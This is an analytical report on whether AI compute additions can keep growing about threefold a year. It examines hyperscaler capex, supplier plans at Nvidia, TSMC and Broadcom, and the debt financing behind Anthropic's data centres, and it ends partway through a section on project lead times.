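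For 2026, however, that adjustment widens the gap between forecast and measured growth. The unadjusted forecasts already imply about threefold growth in additions, while Epoch AI measures 2.5-fold. Higher prices could explain the whole gap, since the doubling of capex that Goldman forecasts would produce 2.5-fold growth if price-performance improved by 24 per cent. Epoch AI's price-performance series ends in 2025, so nobody can yet check this. Timing also explains part of the gap. Hyperscalers spent $330 billion in the first half of 2026, and analysts expect $469 billion in the second, according to a Barron's analysis in Mint (2026). A trend line fitted to all the data since 2024 responds slowly to such a late surge.

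The capex column also gives a rough growth rate for gigawatts, since the number of watts a dollar buys hardly changes. On Goldman's path, hyperscalers would add about 1.7 times as much power capacity in 2028 as in 2026. Amodei's projection for the industry, from 10–15 GW to 100 GW, is a seven- to tenfold increase over the same two years.

### What the companies told investors in October

The four largest spenders reported record capex for the third quarter of 2026, and all but Microsoft raised or kept their plans for the year. Fitzgerald's totals are slightly higher than some press counts because they include equipment acquired on finance leases.

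| Company | Capex, third quarter | Change on a year earlier | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | +114% | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | About +30% | About $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
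| Total | $210 billion | +84% | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

In the spring, Microsoft indicated that its capital spending for 2026 would be about $190 billion (Miami Herald, 2026). It attributed its latest cut, of $5 billion, to late deliveries of capacity from other companies, so the cut is not evidence of weaker demand.

The companies have not given figures for their 2027 spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of $1 trillion is likely. That would be about 37 per cent more than in 2026, enough for compute additions to double if price-performance improves at its trend rate.

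Spending has risen so steeply during 2026 that the 2027 total would be higher even if spending stayed at its fourth-quarter rate. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that the four companies expect to spend about $232 billion in that quarter. At that rate, they would spend $928 billion in 2027, about 25 per cent more than in 2026. To reach Goldman's 54 per cent growth, they would have to raise spending by about 8 or 9 per cent every quarter. Threefold growth in compute additions needs capex to double, which takes increases of about 20 per cent a quarter. Spending rose 22 per cent in the third quarter, and the guidance implies a rise of about 12 per cent in the fourth.

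SpaceX, the owner of SpaceXAI, plans much faster growth. It expects to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, mostly to expand its Colossus data centres, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. Spending would grow 3.2-fold, and the compute it buys would grow 4.7-fold if compute per dollar improves on trend. Adding SpaceX to Goldman's hyperscalers would raise growth in compute additions in 2027 from 2.3-fold to 2.5-fold. But the plan has little contracted revenue to support it, because SpaceX's largest known outside customer for compute, Anthropic, can end most of its commitment on 90 days' notice.

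### What the chip suppliers are preparing for

Suppliers have to commit before cloud companies do, because a chip installed in 2027 needs processor wafers and memory ordered in 2026. Suppliers' plans therefore limit how much any later surge in capex can buy.

Nvidia has raised its forecast for revenue growth in fiscal 2028 (roughly February 2027 to January 2028) from about 70 per cent to 75 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). If price-performance improves at its trend rate, 75 per cent more revenue means 2.6 times as much compute. Nvidia also plans to raise prices that year, by an amount it has not disclosed, to recover higher component costs that it has been absorbing on existing orders. A 10 per cent increase would reduce growth in compute to 2.4-fold.

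Nvidia has already ordered most of the parts it would need for sales to grow 75 per cent in fiscal 2028. Its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $119 billion six months earlier, and long-term memory contracts made up most of the latest rise. Nvidia expects to use $203 billion of this in fiscal 2028. It also expects costs of goods to take 27 to 28 per cent of that year's revenue, so these purchases would support sales of about $740 billion. Sales in fiscal 2027 will be at most about $440 billion, so growth of 75 per cent would bring them to no more than about $770 billion. Nvidia has ordered only $92 billion for fiscal 2029 so far, but it has plenty of time to order more.

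Forecasts for hyperscalers leave out Nvidia's faster-growing customers. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the October quarter was 110 per cent higher than a year earlier, but sales to hyperscalers grew 71 per cent. Sales to everyone else, including smaller AI cloud companies, almost tripled and made up 44 per cent of the total. These other buyers partly serve the same AI developers as the hyperscalers. If their purchases keep growing faster, industry-wide additions of compute will outpace the hyperscaler forecasts in 2027. The quarter also included nearly $20 billion from the new Rubin generation of chips, so the lull between generations that may have held down Epoch AI's recent estimates has ended.

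TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, including Nvidia's, has to plan furthest ahead. It has estimated that its revenue from AI accelerators will grow at a mid-to-high-50s per cent annual rate from 2024 to 2029. In October its chairman, C.C. Wei, said the rate "probably will be higher," according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026). If TSMC's share of a chip's final price stays constant, the estimate implies that compute additions will grow 2.3- to 2.4-fold a year.

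Wafer counts give a check that does not depend on prices. TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026* reports TSMC's projection that demand for AI accelerator wafers would grow 11-fold over that period, or 1.8-fold a year. If each square millimetre of chip does 1.35 times as much work every year, as Dean assumed in the *AI 2027* compute forecast, compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year, which matches Epoch AI's measurement. TSMC expects capacity for its newest processes, 2-nanometre and A16, to grow 70 per cent a year, which gives 2.3-fold by the same calculation. But phone makers also use these processes, and capacity for a new process grows fast partly because it starts near zero.

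TSMC's capex is growing more slowly than its customers'. It plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, more than the $53.6 billion analysts had expected, according to S&P Global (2026). It has not given a figure for 2027. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), an account of TSMC's October earnings call, reports an average analyst forecast of $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs expecting $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. Those forecasts mean increases of 21 to 45 per cent over 2026. They can't be converted into compute the way a cloud company's capex can, because a chip factory produces for many years. TSMC's output therefore depends on all the equipment it has accumulated, and even a flat budget adds capacity.

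TSMC expects new 3-nanometre factories to start volume production in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and in Japan and again in Tainan in 2028. It used to stop adding capacity to a process once it reached its target, so building more 3-nanometre factories is a bet that demand will last. TSMC has also sent staff to American data-centre sites to check on construction and power supply, and Wei said the reports were good. The company has raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth twice since the spring, from more than 30 per cent to 44 per cent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) and S&P Global.

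Memory is the tightest constraint. If additions of peak computing speed grew 2.3-fold in 2027 but memory supply grew by only the 27 per cent that TrendForce expects, each new unit of speed would come with about 45 per cent less memory and do less useful work, unless makers moved production from other server memory to HBM. Scarcity has raised memory makers' profits. 聯合新聞網's *AI需求 魏哲家：強勁至2029年* reported that Wei called a gross margin of 86 per cent in the memory business astonishing. Such margins give memory makers a strong reason to build factories. Once those open, prices should fall and the same capex should buy more compute.

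### Contracts and cash behind the spending

Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. At Amodei's prices, rent repays the construction cost in about three to four years. A cloud company with a tenant that pays for that long can recover its money on an existing site even if compute never triples again. It risks losing money on sites that have no tenant yet and on tenants that cannot pay.

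Firm contracts cover only part of the spending. Anthropic has committed about $262 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, running into the 2030s, while those three companies plan to spend about $590 billion on capex in 2026 alone. The firm commitments also shrink at each step from the suppliers towards the people who use AI. As of the end of September, Alphabet, Google's parent, had promised its suppliers $924 billion in future purchases, plus $152 billion for leases that had not begun and other obligations. Anthropic's commitment to Google is about an eighth of those purchases, and Anthropic's own customers have committed far less to Anthropic. However, Alphabet also uses much of its compute for search, advertising and its own models, and it sells chips and cloud services to many others.

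Cloud revenue is the best evidence of future demand. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $30.7 billion, and revenue at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, grew 39 per cent to $46 billion. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that AWS could grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, told Barron's that the growth of Anthropic and OpenAI shows people are willing to pay for AI services, and that she thinks concern about overspending is exaggerated. But Goldman's strategists estimate that AI users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on applications for the hyperscalers to earn strong returns, which is about twelve times Anthropic's revenue run rate at the end of October.

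The companies' spending has been growing faster than the cash their businesses bring in. In June, Epoch AI (2026) fitted trends to the accounts of the five hyperscalers from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Cash capex had grown about 70 per cent a year and operating cash flow, the money a business generates before any investment, about 23 per cent. On these trends, capex overtakes operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, or a quarter earlier or later depending on where the fit begins. Epoch AI estimated that capex had already overtaken operating cash flow at Oracle and was doing so at Amazon. It expected the same to happen at Alphabet in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in 2028.

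Capex exceeded operating cash flow sooner than that at Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capex, turned negative in the second quarter of 2026 for the first time since it went public, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). In the third quarter it was minus $9.1 billion, Meta's was minus $2.1 billion and Amazon's was minus $33.5 billion. Only Microsoft's was positive, at $18.6 billion. Part of Alphabet's shortfall came from a European Commission fine and from building up inventory for chip sales, and Amazon collects much of its cash in the fourth quarter. All five companies remain profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over the years it is in use.

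The four largest companies lost about $900 billion in market value after reporting their results. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta plans to raise $95 billion the same way.

Bank of America expects hyperscaler capex of $1.16 trillion in 2027 and negative free cash flow of about $163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). This implies operating cash flow of about $1 trillion, close to the $980 billion that Goldman Sachs projected in May. If capex instead doubled to about $1.6 trillion, as threefold growth in additions would require, the hyperscalers would need about $600 billion from lenders, shareholders or their reserves that year.

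The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026) reported a July warning from Moody's that capex plans could "threaten credit quality" at the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave, which together had about $460 billion of direct debt. Moody's did not doubt the investment-grade ratings of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but it rated Oracle two notches above junk, the grades that many funds won't or aren't allowed to hold, and gave it a negative outlook. S&P Global had cut Oracle to one notch above junk a month earlier. Oracle has the least room to borrow of the five hyperscalers, and as a partner in OpenAI's Stargate project it depends heavily on a developer that has yet to show it can pay for everything it has planned.

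### How earlier capex forecasts turned out

Analysts have underestimated hyperscalers' capital spending every year since 2024. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, their forecasts implied growth of about 20 per cent, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). In December 2025, analysts expected spending of $527 billion for 2026. The table compares these forecasts with Vanguard's figures for actual spending, on the assumption that both cover roughly the same companies.

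| Year | Growth expected | Actual growth | Actual spending ÷ expected spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20% | 56% | 1.30 |
| 2025 | 20% | 73% | 1.44 |
| 2026 | 27% | 87% (on course) | 1.47 |

Forecasts for 2027 have risen even more. Barron's found that analysts had raised their initial estimates for the five hyperscalers by an average of 183 per cent, compared with a usual revision of 33 per cent over the past decade. The estimate for Alphabet went from $82 billion to $301 billion. TrendForce has raised its forecast of 2027 growth from 50 to 60 per cent, and Goldman's strategists called the 2027 consensus "likely too conservative". According to Saxena (2026) in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, an equity analyst forecast in September that the four largest hyperscalers would spend $1.8 trillion through 2028. The companies' guidance for 2026 plus $1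 trillion in 2027 would nearly reach that total a year early.

Analysts now expect the hyperscalers' capex to grow by about 42 per cent in 2027. If they are underestimating growth by as much as they did in the past three years, capex will grow by between 84 and 109 per cent. Compute additions would then grow 2.7- to 3.1-fold at trend price-performance, or 2.3- to 2.6-fold if chip prices rise by a fifth. Threefold growth in 2027 is therefore within the range of past errors, though no forecast for the hyperscalers includes it.

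But three errors in the same direction during one boom are weak evidence about when the boom will end. Hyperscaler capex fell by 3 per cent in 2023, after growing by 35 per cent in 2021 and 21 per cent in 2022. Goldman's economists track indicators such as chip-equipment imports and rental prices for AI chips, and found all of them near the top of their range since 2022. These indicators suggest that a slowdown is not imminent, but they don't show what will happen in 2028.

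In 2024 the hyperscalers spent about $56 billion more than analysts had expected, and they could pay for it from their own cash flow. The same percentage errors in 2027 would mean an extra $330 billion to $520 billion, when their operating cash flow no longer covers even the spending analysts expect.

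## How lenders finance AI data centres and what they depend on

Lenders are paying for much of the capacity that Anthropic is adding. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), other companies have since borrowed nearly all of that sum, $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for buildings, all for Anthropic's use. These companies repay the debt with the rent that Anthropic pays them.

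### The $34.5 billion for chips

The chips are Google's TPUs, supplied by Broadcom. They arrive in racks, cabinets of connected servers, and the deal covers more than 1 GW of them. Two asset managers, Apollo and Blackstone, led the lending in June 2026. In Apollo (2026), one of the firm's partners called it the largest private financing ever executed. The money moves in four steps:

1. Apollo's Atlas SP Partners unit set up a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that holds the assets and debt of this one deal.
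2. The SPV borrows from investors, adds some equity and buys the racks.
3. Anthropic leases the racks from the SPV for five years.
4. The SPV uses the lease payments to pay interest and repay the debt.

The racks are collateral that the lenders can claim if Anthropic stops paying. Because the special-purpose vehicle (SPV) owns nothing else, lenders can see exactly which payments and equipment back their loans.

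The lenders release the money as racks arrive, in about 16 stages averaging roughly $2 billion each, over a little more than a year. Epoch AI expected the SPV to have drawn about $24 billion by the summer of 2027. If Anthropic defaulted halfway through, the lenders would have paid only for equipment that had already arrived.

The debt comes in three classes. The SPV has to repay the two senior classes, A1 and A2, before the junior class, B, gets anything.

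| Class | Amount | Yearly interest | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The Paypers reported that banks bought the A1 notes and investors in asset-backed credit bought the A2 notes. Quartz reported that about half of the total went to investors outside the original group.

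Broadcom's backstop is a promise to cover part of the lenders' loss if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom told its shareholders that it could owe at most $29 billion. The amount it could owe rises as racks go into service and falls as Anthropic pays. The maximum is $1 billion less than the senior debt, probably because Anthropic will have started paying before the last racks arrive. After a default, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and either would reduce what it owes.

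A2 investors accept an interest rate 2.75 percentage points lower than B investors do. On $24 billion, that saves up to $660 million a year, which would otherwise be passed on to Anthropic in its rent. Epoch AI treats the gap as the backstop's maximum value, because part of it could be due to A2 investors getting paid first.

If Treasury bonds yield between 4 and 5 per cent, the whole $34.5 billion costs about 6 per cent a year. Repaying it in equal instalments over five years would take about $8.2 billion a year. The contract's payment schedule is not public, so this figure is an illustration of the size of the rent the lenders are counting on. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was twice that annual figure.

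### The $15.2 billion for buildings

Five project companies borrowed the money for the buildings before construction began. Each will own one site and rent it to Fluidstack, a supplier of computing capacity, which will rent the space to Anthropic. Under this approach, which Anthropic's prospectus calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases capacity while outside partners supply the land, power and daily operations. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* explains that the company wants to depend less on suppliers that also compete with it in AI.

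Epoch AI lists the power available to the computing equipment at each site and the debt financing the site. The last column shows the ratio of the two.

| Site | Developer | Power for computing | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
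| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |
| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.2 billion | $10.6 million |

The last two sites have over 50 per cent more debt per megawatt than the first three. They may be more expensive to build, or their developers may have borrowed a larger share of the cost.

At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf has promised to fund completion of the buildings. Fluidstack starts paying rent as each building is ready, under a ten-year lease that it can extend twice, by five years each time. Google's backstop for that rent takes effect only when the lease begins. If Fluidstack then stops paying, Google can pay the missing rent and take over the lease, or make a single payment that goes towards the debt. In return for its support, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

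The Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75 per cent, two points more than the A2 notes, even though a building outlasts a chip by decades. Chips start earning rent soon after delivery, while the building's lenders wait through construction without Google's protection. Epoch AI also thinks the conditions and limits on Google's support keep the rate up.

### The October deal and the notes that replace rent

On 26 October 2026, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, Broadcom announced a second chip financing of $63 billion, almost twice the size of the first. A new SPV will buy Broadcom's accelerators and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the senior loans, and Blackstone is committing money to the junior loans. Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) put the senior loans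 at about $43.5 billion.

| | June 2026 deal | October 2026 deal |
|---|---|---|
| Total financing | $34.5 billion | $63 billion |
| Senior debt | $30 billion (87%) | About $43.5 billion (69%) |
| Junior debt | $4.5 billion (13%) | About $19.5 billion (31%) |
| Most that Broadcom could owe | $29 billion | About $43 billion |

Broadcom again supports only the senior lenders. It has agreed to pay the difference if the equipment sells for less than 72.5 per cent of the amount outstanding, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. The debt without its support is more than four times as large as in June. Either lenders have become more willing to depend on Anthropic and its racks alone, or Broadcom has become less willing to support them. The interest rate on the junior loans would help show which, but the companies have not published it.

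Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion directly. Under an agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026, Anthropic can issue Broadcom convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares, but only to pay the quarterly fees on a chip lease. Rijo found that the agreement rules out drawing any of the money in cash. Reuters calculated in *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* that the notes could cover about a third of the five-year, $125.2 billion lease.

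The notes carry interest at 9 per cent a year, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the agreement, the rate rises to 13 per cent and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85 per cent of the market price. Converting would give it about $118 of shares for every $100 it is owed. A billion dollars of rent deferred for five years grows to $1.56 billion at 9 per cent and $1.90 billion at 13 per cent.

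Anthropic said it did not expect to sell any of these notes before its initial public offering. It has also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit. Some defaults would make much of the lease payments due at once and limit Anthropic's use of the notes to cover them. The facility therefore helps with a cash shortage but could be unavailable in a crisis.

### What a default would cost, and whom

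Suppose the SPV in the June deal has drawn all $34.5 billion and repaid nothing when Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom arranges a sale, and the racks sell for 40 per cent of the debt, or $13.8 billion. All of that goes to the senior lenders, who are owed $30 billion, and Broadcom pays them the remaining $16.2 billion. The junior lenders lose all of their $4.5 billion.

Broadcom would have sold the racks to the SPV, so it would in effect be refunding about 47 per cent of the price. The table shows the same calculation for other sale prices, excluding legal costs and unpaid interest.

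| Sale price as a share of the debt | Sale proceeds | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $32.8 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $1.7 billion |
| 80% | $27.6 billion | $2.4 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion |
| 60% | $20.7 billion | $9.3 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion |
| 40% | $13.8 billion | $16.2 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion |
| 20% | $6.9 billion | $23.1 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion |
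| 0% | Nothing | $29.0 billion | $1.0 billion | $4.5 billion |

Junior lenders lose everything if the racks sell for less than 87 per cent of the debt, a small fall in value for computer hardware, so they depend almost entirely on Anthropic's payments. Senior lenders lose money only if the racks are nearly worthless or Broadcom can't pay. That explains why credit-rating agencies gave most of this debt an investment-grade rating, as The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) reports, even though none of the three main agencies had then published a rating for Anthropic.

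A sale at 40 per cent of the October deal's $63 billion would bring in $25.2 billion. If the 72.5 per cent applies to the whole $63 billion, Broadcom would add $20.5 billion. The senior lenders would then get all their money back, and the junior lenders would recover about $2 billion of their $19.5 billion.

### What an old chip is worth

If price-performance keeps improving by 49 per cent a year, new chips that match the performance of a three-year-old rack will cost 30 per cent of what the rack cost (1 ÷ 1.49³). Buyers who can get new chips have little reason to pay more than that for the old rack.

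Anthropic's repayments protect the lenders as the racks lose value. The next table shows the June deal, assuming the SPV spends the whole $34.5 billion on racks at once and repays it in five equal instalments at 6 per cent interest.

| Years into the lease | Debt still owed | Cost of matching the racks with new chips | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $28.4 billion | $23.2 billion | $5.2 billion |
| 2 | $21.9 billion | $15.5 billion | $6.4 billion |
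| 3 | $15.0 billion | $10.4 billion | $4.6 billion |
| 4 | $7.7 billion | $7.0 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 5 | Nothing | $4.7 billion | None |

On these numbers, the racks are worth less than the debt for most of the lease, but never by more than about $6 billion, and the junior notes would absorb much of that gap. A sale at 40 per cent with nothing repaid is a much harsher case. At 49 per cent a year, racks take about 2.3 years to lose that much value, and Anthropic would have been paying for most of that time. Such a sale would require the market for compute to collapse soon after the racks arrived.

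How much value a rack keeps depends on how fast new chips improve, and the pace has been uneven. Price-performance rose 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, and at that rate a three-year-old rack would keep 84 per cent of its value. It would keep 52 per cent if rising component prices hold the gain to 24 per cent a year, and 14 per cent if price-performance rises for three years at its 2025 rate of 91 per cent.

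Old chips have so far held their rental value better than the 49 per cent annual improvement in price-performance suggests. Rental prices would fall by about a third a year if they followed that trend, but they rose in early 2026 and stayed high. Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which xAI opened in 2024.

These prices reflect a shortage. When a company can't get new chips, an old chip is worth as much as the work it does, even if that exceeds the cost of a replacement. If supply caught up with demand, the same chips could quickly lose most of their value. Strong prices in 2026 are therefore good evidence that lenders could recover their money in a shortage, but not that they could do so in a year when AI developers were failing to pay their rent.

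Useful life is harder to observe. Anthropic has agreed to pay for its TPUs until they are five years old, which suggests it expects to have work for them that long. But an operator whose site has no spare power could gain by replacing working chips sooner. At the usual yearly gain in work per watt, a three-year-old chip needs about 2.7 times as much power as a new one to do the same work.

It may also be harder to find a new tenant for TPUs than for Nvidia's chips. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA told Fortune that the risk is higher with TPUs because fewer companies build their software around them, as UA.News reported. Google runs its own services on TPUs and is the obvious buyer, but without another obvious buyer, a seller would struggle to bargain over price.

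### Where the growth trend enters

Nothing in these contracts requires AI compute to triple. Anthropic owes the same rent whether the industry's compute triples in a year or doesn't grow at all, and Broadcom's backstop doesn't depend on the trend either, provided Broadcom stays solvent. Broadcom's software business alone earned $5.6 billion in operating income, before some shared costs, in the quarter to 3 May 2026. At that rate, about nine months of software profit would cover the $16.2 billion in the default example.

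Faster improvement in chips' price-performance helps compute to triple each year, but it also makes lenders' collateral obsolete and lowers its resale value. A lender with racks to sell would prefer strong demand and a shortage of new chips. The situation in 2026 is close to that, but a shortage would make threefold growth harder to reach.

The trend matters to lenders first through the tenant's revenue. Anthropic's five-year equipment leases from Broadcom cost about $32 billion a year, a little under half of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. It also has other suppliers to pay, and Tom's Hardware estimated that its five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year once fully delivered. At $1.50 of revenue per dollar of compute, Anthropic would need sales of about $155 billion a year, nearly double its run rate at the end of October. With the cash it has raised, Anthropic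 can get through several years of flat revenue. Lenders need its sales to double roughly once more during the leases, which is much less than tripling every year.

Interest rates and investors' demand for AI debt also matter, because the first lenders often plan to sell the debt. According to The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO’s Big Winner*, the banks in the October deal plan to sell its debt on the bond market in 2027. If rates have risen or investors have turned against AI by then, the banks would have to accept a loss or keep the loans, and they would have less capacity to finance the next deal. SpaceX sold $25 billion of investment-grade bonds in June, and The Business Times reported that their price immediately fell far enough to stun the lenders.

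Lenders who finance the buildings wait longer to be repaid. Fluidstack's lease at Lake Mariner runs for ten years, while Anthropic's chip leases run for five. In the second half of the building's lease, someone has to fill the site with newer chips or keep using the old ones, which draw more power for the same work. If no one does, the lenders depend on Fluidstack's and Google's promises.

The strongest link is through deals not yet signed. Broadcom (2026) presents the June financing as the start of a programme to fund more than 20 GW of computing capacity by the end of 2028 for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. At about $35 billion a gigawatt, the chips alone for 20 GW would cost roughly $700 billion. Lenders to later deals will look at how the first ones have gone. If Anthropic pays on time, they may accept lower rates and less support from Broadcom. A missed payment in 2027 would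 raise the cost of every later deal, even one with a different tenant.

### Whether finance will limit growth

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to limit the leading AI developers' compute in the near term. Its main evidence is that investors lent nearly $50 billion for a project that Anthropic announced when its revenue was a small fraction of that sum. Investors also bought $4.5 billion of notes that lacked Broadcom's support. Epoch AI thinks a record of payments would attract more lenders and make later deals larger and cheaper. After the October deal, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said it showed that "there is capital available to finance such growth," according to Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Partners With Wall Street Bigwigs To Forge $63B Deal*.

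The timing weakens part of this case. By Epoch AI's own figures, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, and the $34.5 billion deal came in June. The deal's lenders were therefore relying on a much larger company than the one that announced the project. Only the building debt could show whether investors would lend against a small developer's future growth, and most of that debt depends on Google's credit.

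Scale is a bigger problem. The two Broadcom financings total $97.5 billion, which the SPVs will draw over more than one year. Threefold growth in compute additions would leave the hyperscalers alone about $600 billion short of cash in 2027. The Broadcom deals show that lenders will supply tens of billions of dollars at a time, but not that they will supply hundreds of billions every year. Won Kim, who heads Broadcom's AI infrastructure partnerships, said in Apollo's announcement that demand for compute was "growing faster than traditional capital markets can accommodate." He was promoting a private alternative, but his claim matters for the October banks because they hope to sell in the ordinary bond market.

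Critics worry more about who has promised to cover the losses than about the supply of money. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, told Fortune that supplier guarantees can protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that the financing amounts to a concentrated bet on the revenue of two companies. The rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that Broadcom's risk would increase if it made several such deals in a short time; the October deal came less than five months after the first.

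Together the two backstops could cost Broadcom up to $72 billion, more than the $66.7 billion it owed on its own borrowings in May. Its operations generated $10.5 billion of cash in the quarter to 3 May, so covering the full amount would take about 21 months at that rate. The two backstops will probably not reach their maximums at the same time, because the first should be shrinking by the time the second peaks.

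Broadcom expects Anthropic to be its largest compute customer in 2027, and it had promised its own suppliers $128 billion, nearly all of it for fiscal 2027 and 2028. If Anthropic defaulted because demand for AI had fallen, Broadcom would have to pay the lenders just as it lost its largest buyer and still owed for parts. The racks would also be hard to sell, so the fall in demand would weaken all of the lenders' protections at once.

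Broadcom also relies on the growth trend more than most suppliers. It expects AI chip revenue to double from about $115 billion in fiscal 2027 to $230 billion in fiscal 2028, which would mean about three times as much compute if compute per dollar keeps improving at its trend rate. It offers the backstops partly to win those sales. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Fortune that Broadcom needs such arrangements to compete with Nvidia, which also supports financing for some large customers. Broadcom warns in its risk disclosures that backstops could increase its fixed obligations and reduce its flexibility.

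Both views can be right because they cover different periods. Lenders have the money for the next gigawatts, which is all Epoch AI claims. But if Broadcom provided a $29 billion backstop for each of the planned 20 GW, it would have promised up to $580 billion, before subtracting what tenants had repaid. That is nearly nine times its current debt, and more than it could plausibly promise. Most of the later lenders would have to accept less protection, as the junior lenders did in October, or find other guarantors such as Google. Anthropic could also borrow in its own name if it gets an investment-grade rating, or pay for some racks with the money from its public offering. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, told The Business Times that Anthropic's current balance sheet would support such a rating. He said the decision will depend on how the agencies view Anthropic's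 future payments, short history and circular ties with its suppliers.

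## Reasons to expect slower growth, and the replies

Lenders have the money for the next few gigawatts, but threefold growth also requires builders to finish sites on time, factories to make enough chips and memory, companies to keep raising their budgets, and customers to pay for what the chips produce. Compute additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a sceptic need only show that one of these limits will keep growth below threefold.

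### Larger projects take longer

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would slow because big projects take longer to pay back. Nobody will buy a thousand times more compute at once, because the returns are too uncertain. The second phase of xAI's Colossus cost nearly $10 billion in hardware alone, and when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Investors prefer to grow in steps of perhaps tenfold, and to see what the product of each step earns before deciding on the next. Each round lasts as long as the lead time, from planning a project to having its product in use, and larger steps have longer lead times.

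| What limits the developer | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Close to zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre and its power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading an existing chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

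Epoch AI's rule is that each tenfold increase in spending on compute adds about one year of lead time. A developer can rent a thousand chips from a cloud company within days, but it has to order tens of thousands and wait about half a year. Larger expansions need new buildings and power stations, and eventually more chip factories, whose equipment alone takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. The rule comes from a rise of four to five years in lead time between $30 million and $300 billion, which is four tenfold steps.

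OpenAI's spending on compute grew 2.2-fold in the year to mid-2025, from about $6 billion to $13 billion. At that pace a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI moved the date to about 2035 to account for longer lead times. Much of that five-year shift depends on Epoch AI's assumption that delays accumulate with each tenfold increase. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so a single extra year for each would add less than two years. Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect of each increase might be half its best guess.

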